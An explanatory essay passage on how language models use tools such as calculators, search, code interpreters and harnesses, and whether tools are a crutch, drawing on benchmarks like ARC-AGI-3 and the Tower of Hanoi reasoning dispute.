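The calculator that returned the final answer tests the opposite skill, accepting a good result. Even with this calculator, GPT-4.1-mini got 18% of the problems wrong. In 66% and 74% of the two Qwen models' remaining errors, the calculator's last output was correct but the model gave a different answer. Some of this may be sensible caution, since a model has reason to doubt a calculator that returns 296 for 12 × 17. But a model that fails both to reject useless results and to use correct ones is not really evaluating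 them.

A tool can also return an answer that is plausible but incomplete. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model can send a question about flu to either of two similar-looking tools. One draws on a web forum and a charity, and returns that people are contagious for five to seven days after symptoms appear. The other cites an epidemiology journal and adds that they are already contagious about a day before symptoms appear. Neither reply contains an error message, so a model that calls only the first tool gets no sign that the answer is incomplete.

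### Learning a tool by trying it

The flu tools are what Hallinan and colleagues call opaque. Some tools are opaque because nobody has documented them properly. Others, such as search engines, are opaque because even their makers can't fully predict them. Their benchmark covers both kinds in three environments:

- **Function calling.** The researchers took BFCL tasks, replaced the function names with meaningless ones and deleted the descriptions. Easier versions restore either the description or the names of the inputs.
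- **Chess.** At each turn the model chooses one of several tools, each of which suggests and plays a move. In one version, the tools are copies of Stockfish set to ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400, and nothing indicates which is which.
- **Search.** Each tool searches a different part of a document collection, such as academic papers or product catalogues, under an anonymous name.

A single call can't show how good a tool is. In chess, for example, a weak engine also suggests legal moves, many of them reasonable, so you can tell it from a strong one only over many games. The difference is large, though, since by the rating formula used earlier, a player rated 1200 should score about one point in a thousand games against an opponent rated 2400.

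In ToolObserver, a model attempts tasks with whatever tool descriptions exist, if any. A second model looks for patterns in the records of these attempts and rewrites the descriptions, and then the cycle repeats. On average, ToolObserver did 18.6% better than earlier methods for improving tool descriptions. When the tools were new at test time, it also used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than the best of those methods, which first explores each tool on its own. ToolObserver instead learns about the tools while using them together on real tasks.

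When tools stay the same from task to task, ToolObserver learns from practice tasks with known answers. A developer who knows the answers to a few hundred typical requests could use it the same way. Without known answers, the editing model has only the tools' output to judge from, and output like the first reply about flu gives it little information.

### The same query 254 times

An agent can also fail to stop. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), an engineer's account from the software company Funnel, describes two runs in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept sending a database the same request, 113 times in one and 254 in the other, even though every call succeeded.

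In one of the two runs, the model tried to get more data from a tool that shows only the first 20 rows of a result. Nothing in the output made it clear that the rest was unavailable, so the model asked again and received the same 20 rows. A failed call returns an error message the model can react to, but here the model would have had to notice that the result hadn't changed.

The two runs came from an experiment in which Funnel randomly assigned users' tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM averaged 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus averaged 18.1. But GLM made 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11, and its tasks took 14% longer. Opus coped with most of the same defects in the tools and instructions, such as references to database tables that did not exist.

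armincat blames the harness more than the model, and recommends tools that state whether a result is complete, a limit on the number of calls, and a check for repeated ones. The check is simple to write. The harness stores the name and inputs of each call, and if the same call returns the same result a third time, it adds a note to that effect instead of the rows. It should compare results as well as inputs, because an agent that waits for a long job to finish has good reason to ask the same question again.

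### What a large set of tools costs

Every call in such a loop also makes the next one more expensive, because the harness resends the whole conversation. Suppose the definitions and instructions take F tokens, and each call with its result adds r tokens. Over n model calls, the model reads

n × F + r × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens in total. With F = 10,000, r = 500 and ten calls, that makes 100,000 tokens for the fixed part and 22,500 for the accumulated results. In a long loop the results take over. If each of those 20-row previews took 400 tokens, the results of 254 identical queries would come to about 13 million tokens of input. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, but it still takes up space in the context.

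In ThinkingBox, the average model call processed between 12,000 and 41,000 tokens, depending on the model and the domain. These tokens include tool definitions, instructions and conversation history. The travel agent, for example, has 38 tools and a 3,684-word policy.

One remedy is to leave out most tool definitions and let the model search for them, as OpenAI's newer models can. The bank in Shi and colleagues' benchmark works similarly. Its agents start with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the bank's documents, and an agent that finds one can run it by passing its name and inputs to a general-purpose calling tool. The documents total 194,562 tokens. An average task needs 18.6 of them, at about 279 tokens each, so an agent that found exactly the right ones would read roughly 5,200 tokens, less than 3% of the text.

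The saving carries a risk that the agent won't find the right document. The best result at launch was 25.5% with search and 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5, when the researchers put the necessary documents straight into the context. Search therefore accounts for about 14 points, and most of the failures came from misapplying the rules once the agent had them. Search can also be slow. GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 when both searched through a command line, but it used 1.7 times as many tokens and took about nine times as long.

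The other remedy reduces r, the tokens that each result adds. Instead of calling tools one by one, the model writes a program that calls them. To add up the value of all returned orders, it might write:

```python
total = 0
for order_id in order_ids:
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order["status"] == "returned":
        total += order["price"]
print(total)
```

With 200 orders of 150 tokens each, separate calls would put 30,000 tokens of records into the context. The program takes well under 100 tokens, and only the total comes back. The model also makes one call, instead of 200 calls spread over 200 round trips or made in parallel in a single turn. But the model never sees the records. If some orders have the status "partly returned", the program leaves them out without an error, whereas a model that read the records might notice them.

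The savings depend on the agent. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares coding agents that could act only by writing code with the same agents using their usual tools, on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects. OpenAI's Codex cost 19.9% less when it could only write code, because it combined several operations in one call. Claude cost 14.4% more, though that difference could be due to chance. Without its specialized file-editing tools, Claude spent more on difficult repairs and failed attempts.

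The same paper cites Fan and colleagues' finding that coding agents use about ten times as much computing on failed runs as on successful ones. At that ratio, if one run in five fails, failures account for 10 / (10 + 4), or 71%, of the computing. An agent that stopped hopeless runs early could then save more than any change to the format of its calls.

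## Is tool use a crutch or a complement to making models more capable?

People who call tool use a crutch may mean any of three things:

- Tools hide a missing ability in tests. A model with a calculator scores well in arithmetic whether or not it can multiply.
- Training with tools stops an ability from forming. A model that always has a calculator never practises multiplication.
- Tools are a stopgap. Better models will multiply unaided, so much of the work that goes into tools now is wasted.

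A calculator may hide a model's weak arithmetic without having caused it. A model that depends on a search engine may still answer better than a much larger model without one.

### Eight disks by hand, fifteen with a program

The best-known dispute over hidden weaknesses began with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and an actor may never be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks.

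The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves one by one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On three of the puzzles, failure set in at about these sizes:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size n | Size at which models failed | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks | 255 |
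| Checker jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers a side | 24 |
| River crossing | – | 3 pairs | 11 |

Near the point of failure, the models also produced shorter reasoning, even though they had most of their token budget left. For two of the puzzles, the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

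Shojaee and colleagues deliberately gave the models no tools. Programs that solve these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the training data, so a correct program would reveal little about reasoning. They compare the rule to an exam in which students integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method. They argue that tools make AI systems more useful and raise their scores but don't improve their reasoning.

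Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month by asking for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. In Python, such a function takes a few lines:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
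    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The program prints 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, writing them out would take about 328,000 tokens, five times what Apple's experiment allowed. Lawsen also pointed out that river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. The revised Apple paper omits those puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks.

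Lawsen's reply is slight. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, but its point about the impossible puzzles was right.

Its main explanation, that models cut long answers short, doesn't account for the failures at eight disks. The 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth. A small, constant error rate per move doesn't explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves. If it solved 99% of those puzzles and had the same chance of error on every move, it would solve 0.99^(255/31), or 92%, of the puzzles with eight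 disks. Instead, almost all of its eight-disk attempts were wrong. The reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't carry out the procedure at that length.

A code interpreter would have hidden that weakness, though the model would still have had to write the procedure. That procedure is in many textbooks, so writing it down is also weak evidence of problem solving. The river-crossing failure counts more against the models, because Claude broke a rule at about the fourth move of a puzzle that needs only eleven. Lawsen tried programs only on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make the failure partly a result of gaps in training data.

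Shojaee and colleagues also question whether a model that can't follow steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Lawsen's result counts against this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to write out the moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi but wrote a correct program for fifteen disks. Describing a procedure and carrying it out are separate skills, and most programmers would also make a mistake somewhere in the 32,767 moves that fifteen disks require.

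### Who did the work?

Hybrid systems do much better on the same puzzle, but it isn't always clear which part is responsible. Marcus describes an experiment on robot control by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University. On a Tower of Hanoi with three blocks, a neural network combined with a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But Marcus acknowledges that it was built for this sort of task, and the planner handled the part that neural models do badly.

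*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) better separates the tool's contribution from the network's, because the tool supplies only memory and the network has to learn the procedure. The models include Mamba, which carries a fixed amount of information from one token to the next and so easily loses track of long inputs. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers gave such models a tool for looking up stored items and trained them on small stacks to see whether they could handle larger ones. In another task, a model received a graph written as Python code, with values for its input variables, and could call `find(x)` to list every place where x occurs. What the models learned carried over to larger graphs with 1,000 nodes. The search tool can't solve the task, so the ability to solve it for larger graphs came from the network.

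Competition mathematics raises the same question of credit. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts included scores with Python on the AIME and on HMMT, a contest for school pupils. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects that pupils take both by hand, so neither should have had a Python setting. A simple example illustrates the objection. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers below 10,000 have digits that add up to 20. By hand, this takes a counting argument with corrections for digits above 9. With Python, it takes one line:

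```python
print(sum(sum(map(int, str(n))) == 20 for n in range(10000)))
```

Both methods give 633, but only the first tests the skills the contest is meant to measure. A score with Python is still a useful measure of whether a model can turn a problem into a program, but it can't be compared with the scores of pupils who had only paper.

A higher score with tools also doesn't show that most of the tool calls helped. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines models that call tools on images while they reason, for example to enlarge a detail. Across six models and five benchmarks, many attempts called a tool and then answered without using the result, which the paper calls "Calling Without Looking". Others used the result but called the tools without a sensible plan. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from a minority of attempts with well-judged calls.

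### Outside help in ARC-AGI-3

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that tools become interesting when no standard program exists for a puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, meets that condition. It puts a model into small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal, and scores the model on how few actions it needs compared with people.

The benchmark's designers at first excluded harnesses from the official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a harness can contain strategies for this kind of game, and the score would then measure the intelligence of the people who wrote it. In the designers' tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The strategy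 in the harness did not carry over to the unfamiliar game.

A rule against all harnesses is hard to keep, because some program has to decide how much of a long game stays in the model's context. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up and 38.3% with two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from turn to turn. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that it still fits in the context. With these settings, the model also produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

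ARC Prize now allows two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and reports their results separately. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing context. Code execution and other tools are off by default, and ARC Prize declares any exception. ARC Prize avoids web search in particular, because a query could leak the private test questions.

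The choice of harness greatly affects the results. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The adapter preserves the model's own work, as scratch paper does for someone in an exam. Unlike the Duke harness, it contains no strategy for the games and computes nothing for the model. 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra by the Foundation's original standard, which excluded help aimed at the benchmark. But the preserved reasoning is opaque, so outsiders can't inspect what passes from one turn to the next.

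### Does practice with a tool crowd out the skill?

Tools could plausibly stop a model from developing an ability. Because reinforcement learning masks the tool's output, the model gets no practice in calculations it hands to the tool. By the end of ReTool's training, nearly every answer contained code.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the tool and one in text alone, and then test both without the tool. Feng and colleagues trained both versions for ReTool, but they tested the code-trained model with its interpreter and the text-trained model without one. If the code-trained model scored about 40% on AIME 2024 without its interpreter, as the text-trained one did, practice with the tool would have improved its unaided reasoning as much as practice in text did. If it scored about 27%, as the model did before either kind of training, the whole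 gain would depend on the tool.

Toolformer came closer to the direct test, and the result was reassuring. Even with its tool calls disabled, it did better on word problems than the model it started from. Houliston and colleagues found that learning to query a database left a model's other abilities almost intact. But both projects trained their models lightly compared with current models, which go through thousands of rewarded attempts. Lin and Xu's results show a small sign of loss. Their tool-using model failed on nine olympiad problems that the text-only model solved, though chance could account for some of those failures.

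The examples that a model learns from probably affect how dependent it becomes. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two possible teachers, open models whose solutions would serve as training examples for a smaller one:

| Teacher | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | Problems with at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.2% | 92.5% | 77.3% | 99.7% |
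| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99.2% | 91.7% | 76.3% | 66.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 are about equally accurate, but MiniMax-M2.7 attempts a third of the problems without any code. A student model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions would see almost none without a tool call. Kadlčík and colleagues found that models copy the call rate of their training examples, so this student would probably use Python on nearly every problem, including those it could solve in text. The same paper treats reasoning without tools as a special case of reasoning with them, in which the model may not write code. This makes it convenient to train one model to do both, provided that the training includes enough problems where code isn't allowed.

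An older study, *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024), compares learning a task with learning a tool for it. It trained models from Meta's 2022 OPT family, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on arithmetic operations one after another. Some models learned to write the answer, and others learned to write a call such as `MULT(5, 7)`. Right after training on each operation, even small models that wrote calls were more accurate than models 100 times their size that wrote the answer.

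This comparison heavily favours the tool, since copying two numbers into a call is much easier than multiplying them. The researchers acknowledge that with a perfect calculator, mastering the tool is the same as mastering the task. They therefore also tried language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, in which the tool was another language model that could be wrong.

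The researchers also measured forgetting, the share of its best past accuracy that a model loses on earlier tasks. If a model reaches 90% on addition and drops to 45% after learning division, it has forgotten (0.90 − 0.45) / 0.90 = 50%. Models forgot a great deal whether or not they used tools, and larger models did not reliably forget less. When the researchers mixed examples of the old tasks into training on the new ones, the models that used tools kept their accuracy, but the others still fell short. So a model has to maintain the skill of calling tools like any other, but that skill seems easier to maintain than calculation. The study never tested the tool-using models without tools, so it doesn't show what they had learned besides calling them.

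Losing practice matters more for some skills than for others. A model doesn't need to multiply ten-digit numbers without a tool, but it does need to estimate roughly how large the product should be, or it can't detect when a broken calculator returns nonsense. GPT-4.1-mini already did badly in Zhang and colleagues' test with a useless calculator.

### The Bitter Lesson and the code interpreter

People who regard tools as a stopgap can cite Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar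 histories. Sutton writes that building in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge then hinders further progress. He identifies search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" predates tool-calling language models. Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." That might seem to count against giving a model a calculator, which contains rules that people discovered.

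Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, rejects that application of Sutton's essay. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker reads Sutton as warning against copying how people think they think. Brooker argues that a Python interpreter doesn't do that but encodes what computer science has learned about the world, and that people have used computers to make discoveries for 80 years. Brooker adds that nothing in the essay suggests running code is a worse way to compute than "a lot of linear algebra", which is what a neural network does.

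Brooker's main argument for tool use is that it costs less. A weak model may fail to count the r's in a word, but it can write a one-line program that always counts them correctly. A stronger model can count them itself, but Brooker estimates that this costs about a million times as much per word. Brooker also describes an Amazon product in which a language model extracts rules and facts from documents and an SMT solver checks an answer against them. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Brooker maintains that language models alone will never be able to do some of what such systems do.

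The efficiency argument holds up well even if models improve. A model that multiplied perfectly in text would still need thousands of tokens for a product that a tool call delivers in a hundred. The reading of Sutton is sound for general tools, because developers don't have to teach an interpreter about each new task, and models learn by reinforcement when to call it. Stockfish also runs on search, one of the two methods that Sutton recommends. Sutton's essay is a stronger objection to systems like Mind's Eye, whose makers prepared templates for 39 types of physics question. Brooker concedes in a footnote that logic solvers are a borderline case, because they rely partly on rules of thumb that people devised.

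### Scaffolds that better models replace

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who worked on its first reasoning models, uses the word "crutch" for harnesses, the extra code that people write to steer a model through a task. "The ideal harness is no harness," Brown says in the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. When people began testing models on the video game Pokémon, Brown preferred to let o3 play without special help and do badly, then wait for better models.

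Brown points out that before reasoning models existed, developers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. Reasoning models then did the same job from a single question, and the extra systems often made them worse. Brown expects today's scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" too, along with routers, which send easy requests to one model and hard ones to another. He therefore advises developers against spending six months building one.

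The development of tool calling partly supports this. In 2022, Karpas and colleagues built a router to send each question to the right module. Current models choose tools from a list of definitions without a router, but they still use calculators.

Brown accepts tools of that kind. In chess, Brown would let a model call a tool that checks whether a move is legal, but wouldn't let it make an illegal move, learn that it was illegal and take it back, because a robot that has broken something can't undo it. Trying the action in a simulation first is fine. Brown also notes that a model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by thinking longer if it doesn't already know it and can't search the web. The prediction that scale will make some software unnecessary therefore applies to code that makes decisions for the model, not to software that gives it information or lets it test an idea.

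### Is a model with Python a victory for symbolic AI?

Marcus, by contrast, sees these tools as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from data with the explicit rules, variables and programs of the older symbolic tradition. He has argued for this combination for decades against prominent opponents such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside." In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) counts OpenAI's o3 as a vindication because it is a neural network that calls Python. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, agrees that such a combination is neurosymbolic by definition.

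Marcus is right as a matter of definition, and was already describing deep learning as one tool among many in 2018. But the definition is too broad to settle much. Even a chatbot with a calculator counts as neurosymbolic, although the network still does everything that makes it a chatbot. "Tools Are All You Need," an essay in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), presents the strongest version of this view. It holds that language models supply fast, intuitive thinking, that external tools can supply slow, deliberate thinking, and that the two together are enough for true artificial intelligence. Reasoning models now do much of the slow thinking themselves.

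GPT-6 Astra's games in ARC-AGI-3 offer evidence for both sides of the dispute. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" but warns that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The result supports the idea that explicit symbols help with reasoning. It also supports Hinton and Sutton, because a neural network learned to produce the symbols, and ARC Prize tests models without a code interpreter by default. If models can build their own symbolic descriptions, the case for a separate symbolic program depends more on its speed and exactness than on networks lacking a kind of thought.

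### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, imagines tools becoming more important as models improve. In a passage collected in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. In an interview quoted on the website of the software company Solenya, he suggests that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters could hold a very productive conversation. It might have to look up facts, but it would be aware when it didn't have the answer.

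On one view, a search engine lets a model use parameters for reasoning that would otherwise store facts. Goedecke is sympathetic to this idea in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, arguing that a request to find the most important email in an inbox shouldn't involve the parameters that store the order of the kings of England. Small models have also improved fast. The original GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored around 44% on MMLU, a broad test of school and general knowledge, and a Gemma model 58 times smaller now scores about 65%.

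Goedecke nevertheless doubts that reasoning can be separated so neatly from knowledge. People learn techniques from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may lose the techniques too. Larger models also form more abstract concepts. A small model may represent only "dog", while a large one also represents "animal" and "pet". Even if a small core were good, people might not want it when much better large models are available.

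Experiments on small models give some support to both sides. Kang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model, using code to check its calculations, outperformed an eight-billion-parameter model at competition mathematics. But a model that looks things up has to recognise when it doesn't have the answer, and small models are poor at this. Llama-3.1-8B answered no every time Cheng and colleagues asked whether it needed help with factual questions.

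### Is the gap closing?

If tools were only a stopgap, the difference between a model's scores with and without them should shrink from one generation to the next. Clean comparisons need the same questions, the same model and one change. These three come close, although only Grok 4 received tools in the strict sense, namely code execution and web search. For the other two, the change was the better management of context described above:

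| Model | Test | Without | With | Gap in points | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC-AGI-3, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | over 99% |

The Grok 4 figures come from Scientific American. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry. Marcus took xAI's chart of these results as proof that scaling alone had reached diminishing returns and that symbolic tools accounted for the improvement. But one model's better results with tools can't show a trend, and part of the gain may have come from web search, which looks up facts and does no symbolic reasoning.

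In the two ARC-AGI-3 rows, the gap grows in points, from 25 to 37, but shrinks as a ratio, from 2.9 times the unaided score to 1.6 times. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the private games are somewhat easier than the public ones. They aren't evidence that outside support is becoming less useful to stronger models.

Meanwhile, unaided scores rose far more than any harness could have raised them. On the private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The best verified score was still 1.5% at the end of June 2026 (Karten, *Continual Harness*), but about two months later Astra scored 62.7%. Brown's advice to accept a terrible score and wait for a better model would have worked very well here. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), so this benchmark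 can no longer separate the strongest models when they have that support. The same will happen on other benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), so further help can add at most two percentage points.

On easier questions, tools can already add little to a strong model's accuracy, or even lower it. In Wu and colleagues' test, always searching barely raised GPT-5.5's factual accuracy, and in Zeng and colleagues' test most frontier models did slightly worse on school mathematics with Python. These questions have become easy for the models, though search and Python can still help with others. Training can reduce a model's need for tools on any fixed set of questions, but it can't supply tomorrow's share prices, and any token budget is too small to write out some calculations.

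### From olympiad medals to checked proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case in which better models made a symbolic tool unnecessary, at least for a time. In 2024, according to Scientific American, Google DeepMind reported AlphaGeometry, a neurosymbolic system that could reliably solve olympiad problems. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in text alone, writing their proofs in ordinary language as the human contestants do. Olympiad problems can be solved with a clever argument of a page or two, which suits a model that reasons in text.

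Scaffolding has returned in work on open research problems. In 2026, GPT-5.5 disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an interview with Brown, the model could do this only with enough scaffolding and computing time. Brown presents this ability as latent in the model. If so, the scaffold revealed an ability that an ordinary test would have missed, rather than hiding a weakness.

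Proof checkers such as Lean have also verified formal versions of several of the AI-written proofs of 2026. A checker reads a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. If the model receives the rejection and tries again, the checker helps it find the proof, much as a Python error message helps a model debug code. If the checker is run only on the finished proof, it confirms the proof but doesn't help find it. A checked proof could have been produced either way, so its existence doesn't show how much of the reasoning the model did unaided. A stronger model will still need the checker, because its proofs will be longer and harder for people to verify.
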